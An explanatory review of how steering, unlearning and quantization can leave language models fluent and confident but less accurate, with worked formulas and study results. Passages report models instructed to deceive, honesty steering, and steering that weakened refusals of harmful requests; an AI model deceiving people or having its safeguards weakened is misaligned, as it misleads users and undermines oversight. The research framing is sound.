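# Degraded but confident outputs caused by safety interventions on language models

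## What the hazard is, and how a damaged model can still sound sure

Language models produce text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers keep changing them after the main training. Some changes are meant to make a model safer by suppressing a harmful behaviour, erasing dangerous knowledge, or limiting the help it gives on certain requests. Others are meant to save memory and money. Any of these changes can make the model's answers less accurate, even on subjects the developer didn't mean to affect, while the text still sounds as fluent and confident as before.

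An intervention is a deliberate change to a model, or to the way it runs, that alters its behaviour. Claims that an intervention caused damage need a comparison with the unaltered model, which is the same model without the intervention, because every language model makes mistakes and only the additional ones are due to the intervention.

*When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (Kim, Kim and Goebel, 2026) gives a medical example of what the damage can look like. A multiple-choice question describes a 66-year-old man with advanced pancreatic cancer who takes delayed-release morphine and has developed tingling and stabbing pains that extra morphine does not relieve. The right option is to add amitriptyline or gabapentin, give dexamethasone, and raise the morphine dose. The unaltered model chose it and explained that the symptoms pointed to nerve pain. A compressed copy chose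 the same option and also named nerve pain, but added that the patient's "history of delayed release morphine and lactulose" may have contributed to the pain. The question as printed doesn't mention lactulose (a laxative) and gives no reason to think either drug contributed to the pain. The unsupported claim appears between sound sentences, in the same even clinical tone.

Other failures are easier to spot. A user who gets "I don't know" or gibberish knows to look elsewhere. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) show the contrast with Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from sale because of its cardiovascular risks. They used two different methods to remove knowledge of the drug, then asked the altered models about it. One model printed abnormal, repetitive tokens, which nobody would mistake for information about the drug. The other produced a made-up description of it.

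### Steering, unlearning and quantization

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers of computation. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to those activations while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour such as refusing requests or sounding formal. The stored model does not change, so removing the vector undoes the effect. Over-steering is steering strong enough to damage abilities that the developer did not mean to affect.

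Unlearning is further training to remove chosen knowledge from a model, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The developer trains the model to forget one set of examples, called the forget set, while retaining another, called the retain set. A weight in the training formula sets how much retaining counts relative to forgetting.

That balance is hard to strike. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a work on unlearning false associations, cites Tan and colleagues as saying that aggressive unlearning harms the model's general usefulness, while cautious unlearning leaves a model that fluently fills the gap with new fabrications. Results from Gu and colleagues are consistent with the concern about fabrication. They tested a model after RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, had removed most of its knowledge of the targeted biology. The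 model declined or expressed uncertainty on 1.36% of questions about that biology, compared with 1.85% for the unaltered model.

Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge or skill that an intervention did not target. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked for it in a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On general prompts about people and other entities, the altered model more often left blanks, assigned people the wrong roles, and gave unsupported numbers. The effect was mild. A second model scored answers against written descriptions of the difference, and even with the most useful description it ranked a random pair of answers correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pope and colleagues found no reliable difference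 on prompts about personality and values.

Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, for example 4 bits instead of 16. People mostly do it to cut costs, and it is not a safety measure. In *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that quantizing a model that handles images and text cut its peak memory use by 37% and made it read the prompt 1.8 times as fast.

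Quantization still belongs with the other two interventions, because it can do similar damage. The changes can also accumulate, since people may quantize a safety-altered model to run it on cheap hardware. A clinic that wants to keep patient records on site has a reason to run a compressed model on its own machines. The damage is far from certain, though. *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports negligible losses for four models on eight biomedical datasets, at both 8 and 4 bits.

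Developers can also limit a model only on certain requests. A visible fallback sends the request to a weaker model and notifies the user. The limit can also be silent, as with the safeguards on frontier AI development that Anthropic announced in June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the relevant passage of the announcement.

### Two kinds of confidence

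"Sure" can refer to either token probability or stated confidence. Before a model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Token probability is the probability the model gave to the token it produced. Stated confidence is how certain the answer sounds, whether it includes a phrase like "I am 95% certain" or is simply a flat declarative sentence. Most users see only stated confidence, so a drug name with a token probability of 40% looks the same to them as one with 99%.

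Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time on the answers it gives with 80% confidence. To put a number on the mismatch, researchers often use expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, counting each group by its size:

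ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 88 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 2 points, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is also 2 points because all the answers fall in one confidence group. After an intervention, the model still gives all 100 answers at 90% confidence but gets only 78 right, which widens the gap to 12 points. The individual answers may look no different, so detecting the change requires scoring the whole batch against an answer key.

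A damaged model can still have a low ECE. In the example, if confidence had dropped to 80% along with accuracy, the gap would have stayed at 2 points, but the model would still have been wrong ten more times in a hundred. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) reports something close to this in one test. Quantizing Llama-2-7B to 4 bits lowered its accuracy at spotting toxic comments by 14% and its average confidence by 13%. The token probabilities would have given a user a hint of the damage, but one-word answers would not have.

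Studies disagree about how often quantization harms calibration. Singh and Sajjad used a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group, and they found that 4-bit and 8-bit quantization generally had minor effects and improved calibration in some cases. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports frequent losses in both accuracy and ECE at low precision. Both findings can be right, because Singh and Sajjad saw the effect change direction between models and between tasks. A result for one compressed model is therefore weak evidence about another.

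### How confidence can survive the damage

Some arithmetic shows why a model's confidence need not reveal that anything has gone wrong. The raw scores for possible tokens are called logits. With only two candidate answers, the probability of the right one is

e^(right score) ÷ (e^(right score) + e^(wrong score))

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 4 and the wrong answer has a logit of 2. Softmax gives the right answer a probability of 88%. If an intervention shifts the logits to 1 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, the model gives the wrong answer 88%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is still 2 but now favors the wrong answer.

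If the intervention had gone only halfway, both logits would be 2.5 and each answer would get 50%. A modest shift can therefore show up as lower confidence, but a shift well past the point where the logits are equal does not. Whether confidence can reveal the damage in practice depends on which kind of shift real interventions produce.

The evidence on quantization leans toward modest shifts. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Proskurina and colleagues, who found that 4-bit compression lowers the probability of the right answer, raises calibration error, and does most of its harm on questions where the unaltered model already had low confidence. *Before the Flip* (2026) reports results on yes-or-no questions about images. Compression to 4 bits changed the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores more than compression to 8 bits did,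 yet only 265 of 9,000 answers changed. Fan and colleagues call it a near miss when the preferred token still scores highest but by a smaller margin.

Some unlearning methods have the opposite effect. Gu and colleagues tested methods that train the model to have higher error on unwanted answers. The probabilities for the first token of an answer became extremely concentrated, often on rare or irrelevant tokens. General knowledge also collapsed, with correct answers on one test falling from 1,591 to 53. Token probabilities would therefore mislead an engineer who used them to detect the damage. A user may notice it more easily, because such models tend to print visible nonsense.

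One reason a damaged model's prose holds up is that most of the words in an explanation are ordinary connecting language. Kim and colleagues examined the procedure that adjusts a compressed model to imitate the original. In one model's medical explanations, generic words made up 75% of the tokens and accounted for 83% of the measured difference that the procedure tries to reduce. Clinical terms made up 22% of the tokens but accounted for only 16% of the difference. The adjustment therefore works mainly on common phrasing and repairs clinical content less than its share of the tokens would suggest.

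An error also affects the text that follows it, because a model chooses each token based on those it has already produced. Fan and colleagues compared two quantized models with their originals and found that the difference in predictions was 2.8 and 3.9 times as large after the texts had diverged as when both models continued from the same text. A reader sees only one of the two texts, and that text can be consistent with its own mistake.

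Language models tend to guess even before any of these interventions are applied. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary training and grading reward a plausible guess over an admission of uncertainty. If they are right, a model that loses a fact will tend to guess in its place unless developers train it not to.

### Flips, or what an average hides

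Developers usually check an altered model by its accuracy on a standard test. That figure can stay nearly still while many individual answers change. A flip is a question whose answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after an intervention. Take a test of 1,000 questions on which the unaltered model gets 850 right and the altered model 840:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
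|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 790 | 60 | 850 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has fallen by one percentage point, but 110 answers have changed, 60 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) credits Dutta and colleagues with showing that a compressed model can be as accurate as the original even when many of its answers have changed in both directions.

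Kim and colleagues found an extreme case. Quantizing four models with a standard method barely changed their average accuracy on three medical tests (36.91% before, 36.96% after), yet the quantized models picked the same option as the originals only 68% of the time. The other 32% includes moves from one wrong option to another, which a count of flips would leave out. The models also did poorly on these tests before quantization, and many of their choices were probably close to guesses, which change easily.

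Flips may hurt some users even when the average user loses little. If 60 answers get worse and 50 get better, one could fairly call most of the changes noise, but the losses and gains may fall on different people. A hospital that tested a model on its own common questions and then installed a compressed copy would want to know whether those questions were among the 60, and the accuracy figure wouldn't show this.

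### Does damage come in stages?

The effects of an intervention may change in stages as its strength increases. At low strength, there is no visible effect. At higher strength, the text stays fluent but becomes less accurate, and at still higher strength it becomes incoherent. If so, the middle range is the dangerous one, because a developer who raises the strength until the writing starts to break will already have passed through it.

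This is a hypothesis, and testing it requires measuring accuracy and fluency separately on the same model at many strengths. Some steering results agree with it. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fluency largely survived moderate steering and got markedly worse only at aggressive strengths. Steering also sharply reduced performance on factual tasks, while formal logic was often less affected. At high enough strengths, outputs do become incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that 20% and then 1% of answers passed a coherence check at the two highest strengths tried on one model, but cautions that these figures do not establish a sharp transition.

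Other results are messier. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) used a commercial tool to steer a small and a large Llama model while the models answered exam questions. They compared steering with asking for the desired style in the prompt. On the small model, steering lowered accuracy from 66% to 46% and coherence from 4.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, so the damage was easy to see. The large model came somewhat closer to the feared case of a damaged model that still sounds coherent. Its accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, while its coherence fell only from 4.9 to 3.9. Across individual answers, coherence and accuracy were only moderately correlated (about 0.30), and even answers with the top coherence score were wrong 10% to 30% of the time.

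*Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that losses of coherence under steering could not be predicted from declines in knowledge or fluency, which suggests that a model's text can become incoherent while it still scores well on a knowledge test. Coherence also broke down at lower steering strengths when the researchers amplified a personality trait than when they suppressed one. The three ranges may well describe some models and some vectors, but it isn't safe to assume that they always come in the same order, or that the absence of gibberish shows which range a model is in.

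### When damage becomes harm

A model's loss of accuracy causes harm only if it affects the subjects the user works on, the answer still sounds sure, the user relies on that answer, and no check catches the error in time.

If 50 of the 60 newly wrong answers in the flip example still sound sure, users act on half of those, and later checks catch four in five, then five errors per thousand questions get through. Without any checks, 25 would get through. These figures are invented, but they show how much the outcome depends on the later steps. A fair account would also subtract the harm avoided through the 50 previously wrong answers that the intervention happened to correct.

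Each condition can fail on its own. The model trained to forget Harry Potter got worse on prompts about people and other entities, so someone using it for other work may be unaffected. A model that prints repeated tokens doesn't sound sure. A programmer may fully trust a wrong answer, but a test suite can catch the error before it causes harm. Experiments on models alone can measure accuracy and how sure the answers sound, but not whether users trust the answers or whether anyone catches the errors.

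The cancer patient's case shows that a damaged output doesn't necessarily cause harm. The compressed model recommended the right treatment, and a doctor who followed the recommendation would have treated him correctly. But the explanation was dangerous, because someone who believed that morphine was contributing to the pain might have cut the dose when the right treatment was to raise it.

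## Experiments on activation steering

Steering is the easiest of the three interventions to study at different strengths. A researcher changes one number and leaves the stored model unchanged, so the original model and a series of steered versions can answer the same questions. The experiments below used open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), because steering requires access to a model's internals. Only the companies that own the leading commercial models can run the same tests on them.

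### Making and applying a steering vector

Building a steering vector starts with pairs of examples that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the behaviour of interest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wanted a vector for honesty. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. Each scenario had two sets of instructions, identical except for a final line telling the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The model answered under both, and the researchers recorded its activations at each layer and averaged them over each answer.

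The simplest way to get a vector from such recordings is to subtract one average from the other:

v = average activation over honest answers − average activation over dishonest answers

The subtraction largely cancels out what the two sets of answers share, such as subject matter and grammar, but keeps any differences between them, intended or not. If the honest answers were also longer or more apologetic, the vector would carry some of that too. In a closely related method, Herbster and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and took the direction it relied on. On their Llama model, this direction nearly matched the one obtained by subtraction.

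While the model runs, the developer adds the vector to the activation h at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. The developer must also choose which tokens to steer, which can greatly affect the result. Herbster and colleagues tested whether the honesty vector could restore honest answers in a model instructed to deceive. A second model rated the unsteered answers 24 out of 100 for honesty. Steering only the model's own answer raised the score to 38, and steering the prompt as well raised it to 75.

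### What the addition does to an activation

How much a given steering strength changes an activation depends on the length of the added vector relative to that of the activation. For example, if an activation has length 100 and a vector of length x is added at right angles to it, the new length is √(100² + x²) and the activation turns by arctan(x/100).

| Length added | Turn | New length | Original signal left after rescaling |
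|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11° | 102 | 98% |
| 50 | 27° | 112 | 89% |
| 100 | 45° | 141 | 71% |
| 200 | 63° | 224 | 45% |

The last column matters because the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models all rescale activations to a standard size before each main step of computation, as Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering*. An activation that has grown to a length of 141 therefore shrinks back, and the information it already held about the text shrinks with it. This hardly matters when the added steering vector has a length of 20, but at a length of 100 the vector makes up as much of the activation as the original information does.

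The same vector also has different effects at different layers. Vu and Nguyen found that activations tend to get longer as they pass through a model. A vector of length 20 that turns an activation of length 100 by 11 degrees would turn one of length 40 by 27 degrees. Researchers also scale their vectors differently, so an α of 4 in one study isn't necessarily stronger steering than an α of 0.5 in another.

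### Honesty, compassion and exam scores

Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of applying a vector. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token, as in the formula above. The other two methods, target steering and mirror steering, first check where an activation lies along the honesty direction. The classifier supplies a threshold between honest and dishonest, and both methods leave alone any activation already on the honest side. Target steering moves every activation below the threshold to one fixed position on the honest side. Mirror steering reflects the activation across the threshold, so one that was only slightly below hardly moves. With ρ for the activation's position, m for the threshold, s for the target and u for the honesty direction (scaled to length 1), the updates for activations below the threshold are:

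target steering: h′ = h + (s − ρ)u

mirror steering: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u

The researchers built a second vector, for compassion, in the same way, to counter instructions to be dismissive. For each method, they chose the strength that produced the most honesty or compassion while keeping the judge's coherence score above a set minimum. They then tested Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The unaltered model scored 82.2%.

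| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

Target steering toward honesty lowered the model's exam score by 16 points, while the judge still gave its writing 87 out of 100, compared with 94 or 95 for the unsteered model. Both results come from the same vector, layer and strength, so they are some of the better evidence that a steered model can stay fluent while it loses knowledge. They don't prove it, because the judge rated answers about the model's own mistakes, while the exam answers were single letters. Nobody checked how the wrong exam answers would have read as prose. Target steering also lowered the model's scores on two tests of written answers. One of them, AlpacaEval, compares steered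 and unsteered answers side by side, which ordinary users don't get to do.

The 16-point loss occurred because target steering treated many neutral activations as lies. Exam questions are neither honest nor dishonest, but on Llama the activations for such neutral text fell around or below the honesty threshold. At the chosen strength, the fixed position to which target steering moved them lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. Mirror steering misclassifies the same text but changes its activations much less. For example, if the threshold is at 0 and the target at 40, a neutral activation at −0.5 moves 40.5 units under target steering, but only 4 units under mirror steering with an α of 4.

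The problem was specific to that model and that vector. Target steering toward compassion lowered Llama's performance by only 4 points, and target steering toward honesty preserved the abilities of a second model, Qwen3.6-27B. A developer could check for this problem in advance by running ordinary text through the model and counting how many tokens fall below the threshold.

Uniform steering did worse as its strength rose. At high strengths of compassion steering, the exam score fell below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A user would have had some warning at these strengths, because answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Even at the moderate strength in the table, the share of repeated four-word phrases within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% over a ten-turn conversation.

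Both kinds of steering increased honesty, as intended, on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target steering and to 75.5% with mirror steering. A developer who looked only at honesty would pick target steering and might never see the exam results.

Lost ability can also make steering look more beneficial than it is. Herbster and colleagues had models play Among Us, a game in which two players must deceive the rest. Steering the deceivers toward honesty raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The researchers attribute the increases to honesty alone because, they say, neither method measurably reduced the model's abilities. But target steering did lower the model's exam scores, so some of its effect on the win rate may have come from the deceivers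 playing worse.

### Fluency and accuracy at the same strength

The idea that damage comes in stages predicts a range of strengths in which text stays fluent while accuracy falls. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* looks like the most direct test of it. The study aimed to make six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters judge arguments by their form. Unsteered models tend to reject a valid argument when its conclusion is absurd, such as that dolphins live in the desert. The researchers trained small networks to predict the activation a model would have had if letters had replaced the meaningful words, and blended that prediction ĥ into the real activation:

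h′ = (1 − α)h + αĥ

An α of 0.5 replaces half of the activation at the end of the argument and less earlier on. The method achieved its aim, raising a score that combines accuracy with resistance to this bias from 58 to 97 on average in English.

The researchers measured fluency by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each token was as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity rose by at most 5% at the steering strengths that worked best, roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and by more than 10% only at 0.8 and above. The researchers had expected the sharp fall in accuracy on factual subjects, since their method deliberately suppresses subject matter.

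Together, the two results don't establish that the models were fluent but wrong at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6. The study gives a figure for the loss of fluency at those strengths, but describes the factual losses only in general terms and in curves covering the whole range. It also measured perplexity on ordinary web text, not on the answers to the factual questions. The honesty experiment, with its 16-point loss at a coherence of 87, is better evidence, as is the work by Sprejer and colleagues, who scored accuracy and coherence on the same answers.

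*Steering at the Source* found almost the opposite pattern. The researchers steered two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters toward and away from six personas, such as "evil", "humorous" and "sycophancy". Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except one that makes things up, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent.

Differences in design may explain part of the conflict. *Steering at the Source* describes adding the vector only to the model's answer, which is very short for multiple-choice questions, whereas Herbster and colleagues also steered the exam question. The two studies also defined coherence differently. In *Steering at the Source*, the judge deducted points for hallucination and confusion, so a fluent answer with an invented fact could score badly. Herbster and colleagues asked their judge mainly about language and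 structure.

In all six personas and both models, amplifying a trait broke coherence sooner than suppressing it. Amplifying an extreme persona pushes the model toward text it would rarely produce, while suppressing one pushes it back toward ordinary text. A steering strength that proved safe for reducing flattery may therefore be unsafe for increasing warmth. On the Qwen model, perplexity rose about equally in both directions, so it would not have shown the difference.

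*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) is the broadest study of the trade-off and reports the worst results. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. On average, a judge gave the steered answers 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all the trials, apparently including very strong settings at which coherence approached zero, so they are a poor guide to the results a careful developer would get.

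As steering strength increased, the target trait grew, peaked and then declined, while coherence fell throughout, so a developer could not strengthen the trait in this model without losing some coherence. This is evidence against a wide middle range of strengths where output stays fluent, at least in a small model steered at a single layer.

Bas and Novak also found that the degradation depended on the behaviour they were steering towards. Steering slightly outperformed prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but did far worse at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). They conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. That may be right, but the scores don't test it directly, because the judge rated how well an answer fitted the persona, not whether its biographical claims were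 true.

### Damage that standard checks miss

A steered model that passes an exam and writes well may still have changed in other ways. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compared the effects of steering meant to reduce social bias in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and fine-tuned models, which have had further training. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores hid this difference. The result is worrying for developers because nearly all the models people use are fine-tuned.

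To catch such changes, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, ran five steering methods on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 17 datasets. They summarised the side effects in a measure called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)² over all untargeted tests)

Squaring the changes keeps gains and losses from cancelling out. Suppose a developer runs ten untargeted tests. One score rises by 30 points, another falls by 30, and the other eight don't change. The average change is zero, but the entanglement is 13 points.

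The side effects varied widely by behaviour. Reasoning changed little, with entanglement below 2% in every case, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have found little wrong. Social behaviours, such as uncritical agreement with the user, suffered most, with losses as high as 76%. Steering meant to stop models from contradicting the text they were given also shifted their political opinions, to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B. These shifts were largest when the researchers skipped a check on how much the vector changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions.

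Siu and colleagues also divided each method's benefit by its entanglement. The ratio was above 1 in 13 of 15 combinations of method and model for steering against bias. For steering against hallucination, the use that matters most for accuracy, it was above 1 in only 2 of 15 combinations and negative in four, which means hallucination got worse.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that steering models to rely on a supplied document also made them more susceptible to irrelevant or misleading documents. They used five methods, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, to make the models follow the document when it contradicted what they had learned in training, which is useful when the document is newer than the model. The steering worked, and performance on standard tests of fluency, general knowledge and mathematics largely held up. The models could also still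 answer from memory when they had no document.

An AI office assistant might search a company's files before it answers. If the search returns the travel policy of the wrong subsidiary, the unaltered model might ignore it, while the steered model might be more likely to repeat its figures. The answer would sound normal and even have a document to support it. A test without misleading documents can't reveal this fault, however many questions it contains.

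Both Siu and colleagues and Goyal and Daumé also report that some kinds of steering weakened models' safeguards against harmful requests.

### Gentler ways to steer

Other researchers have tried to get the benefit of steering with less of the damage, and some of their results are encouraging. Vu and Nguyen's angular steering rotates an activation instead of adding to it. The method rotates the part of the activation that lies in a plane defined by the behaviour's direction and one related direction, and leaves the activation's length and everything outside the plane unchanged. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point toward the behaviour.

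Rotating an activation within a plane should have a mild effect because it changes only the part of the activation that lies in that plane. If an activation of length 100 has a part of length 20 in the plane, even a half-turn moves it by only 40 units, whereas adding a steering vector can move it any distance.

Vu and Nguyen tested models of 3 to 14 billion parameters at steering angles spaced 10 degrees apart around the full circle. Scores on six benchmarks mostly stayed near those of the unaltered models, and sometimes exceeded them. The main exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores dropped at angles between 160 and 280 degrees. Part of its drop in arithmetic came from correct answers given in the wrong format. Without the adaptive rule, the 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, while the larger ones stayed coherent.

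This is evidence against the view that steering must damage a model, with two reservations. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a loss of three or four points could go unnoticed. The cap on how far the method can move activations also limits how much it can change behaviour. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that angular steering produced the intended behaviour less than 10% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, the model on which Vu and Nguyen had also seen their weakest effect. Some of the preserved accuracy may therefore reflect a weak intervention.

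Nguyen and colleagues offer an alternative called COAST, which treats steering as an optimisation problem. The developer decides how closely the new activation x must align with the target direction, and keeps its length equal to that of the original activation h. Many activations meet both conditions. COAST searches for the one with the least collateral damage, which the researchers define as

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

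The matrix Σ records how strongly ordinary text activates each direction, and which directions it activates together. Suppose the average squared activation is 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and the two are unrelated. The penalty for a move of 2 units is then 36 along the first direction and 4 along the second.

If the target direction is the North Pole of a globe, the required alignment fixes a latitude. Simple rotation moves the activation straight north to that latitude. COAST moves it east or west along the latitude to a point where the change disturbs less of what the model normally uses.

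On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell as measured collateral damage rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Developers might therefore use the damage measure to forecast side effects, although a close correlation was likely anyway because stronger steering worsens both quantities. At equal steering success, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain addition did.

COAST had little advantage over simple rotation. Averaged over strengths, its accuracy was 0.3 points higher on two models, 0.25 points lower on a third and about the same on the fourth. Most of COAST's advantage over plain addition seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which simple rotation also does. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that finer tuning of the search would remove the cases in which COAST was less accurate than simple rotation.

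*Steering at the Source* traced each persona to three attention heads, small components that carry information between tokens, and reduced the damage by steering only those. This gave the best balance of persona and coherence in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 on Llama-3.1-8B. The method was less reliable for amplifying harmful personas, where steering other parts of the model sometimes did less harm to exam scores.

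### Accuracy without confidence

These studies measured accuracy, text quality, or both. None of the eight in the table reports calibration, so they can't show whether a steered model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

| Study | Accuracy | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues | MMLU | Judge's scores, predictability to the unaltered model |
| *Abstract Activation Spaces* | Logic and factual questions | Perplexity on web text |
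| *Steering at the Source* | MMLU, following instructions | Judge's scores, perplexity |
| Bas and Novak | Not measured | Judge's scores |
| Goyal and Daumé | MMLU, mathematics, questions with and without documents | Perplexity |
| Siu and colleagues | Reasoning and factual tests among 17 datasets | Not a main measure |
| Vu and Nguyen | Six short benchmarks | Perplexity |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same six benchmarks | Perplexity |

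*Steering at the Source* and Vu and Nguyen both computed perplexity by running the steered model's text through the unaltered model. This measures how probable the text is under the original model, and a false sentence in ordinary English can be highly probable. So although perplexity is calculated from token probabilities, it doesn't show how confident the steered model was, or whether it was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

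The missing confidence measurement would be easy to make on multiple-choice exams. A model assigns a probability to each of the four letters, so the run that measured the 16-point loss could also have recorded whether the probability of the chosen letter fell by a similar amount or stayed the same. Stated confidence would take more work to measure, because someone would have to grade written answers for hedging as well as correctness. Honesty steering would be a good place to start, since a vector that produces more admissions of error might also produce more hedging when the model is uncertain.

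## Experiments on unlearning and safety fine-tuning

Unlearning changes the stored model, so the damage remains unless the developer kept a copy of the original, whereas a developer who has steered a model too hard can reduce the steering strength. The kind of damage depends largely on the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimize, and most of the experiments use one of three objectives.

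### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training raises the probability of the text in the training data. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. For each question x with an unwanted answer y, it lowers

L = average of log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) applied the method to language models and reported little or no loss of general ability in the larger ones.

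Later results were worse, and the formula suggests why. The log of an answer's probability has no lower limit. Cutting the probability from 10% to 1% lowers the log by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 1% to 0.1%, although a user would hardly notice the second cut. For a single token, the push on its raw score is proportional to 1 − p, which rises from 0.1 at a probability of 90% to 0.999 at 0.1%. Training therefore pushes hardest after the model has already stopped giving the answer, and it changes parameters that the model needs for other things.

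*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that after gradient ascent, a model answered questions by repeating the word "always", even when the questions came from the retain set. It stopped revealing the unwanted facts only because it could no longer write a sentence.

The usual fix is to add a second term that rewards good performance on the retain set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes two versions. One continues ordinary training on the retain set, and the other penalises any change in the model's next-token probabilities on that set.

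### Negative preference optimization

A different repair changes the forgetting term itself. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) started from a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and kept only the rejected ones. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the unaltered model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) then lowers

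L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

As r approaches 0, this loss approaches 0 and can go no lower. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to that floor. Differentiating the formula shows the effect on each training step, which equals the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β):

| Probability relative to the unaltered model | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
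|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

When β is 1, the training updates that lower an answer's probability become very weak once that probability has fallen a hundredfold. When β is small, the same fall hardly weakens them, and *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method becomes gradient ascent as β approaches 0.

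NPO's inventors proved that it diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, but a long or badly tuned run can still seriously damage the model. In tests by Gu and colleagues, NPO was among the methods that badly damaged general knowledge.

### Representation misdirection

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced both a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The method ignores the model's answers and works on the activations at a chosen layer. The developer first draws a random direction u and fixes a length c. Training then pulls the activations for forget-set text toward the point cu, while holding those for retain-set text where the unaltered model had them:

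L = average over forget set of ‖h − cu‖² + α × average over retain set of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the current activation, h₀ is the unaltered model's activation for the same text, and α is the weight on the retain term. Both terms are squares, so neither can fall below zero, which gives training a natural stopping point. RMU resembles steering with a meaningless vector, except that the effect is built into the model and is triggered by the subject of the text.

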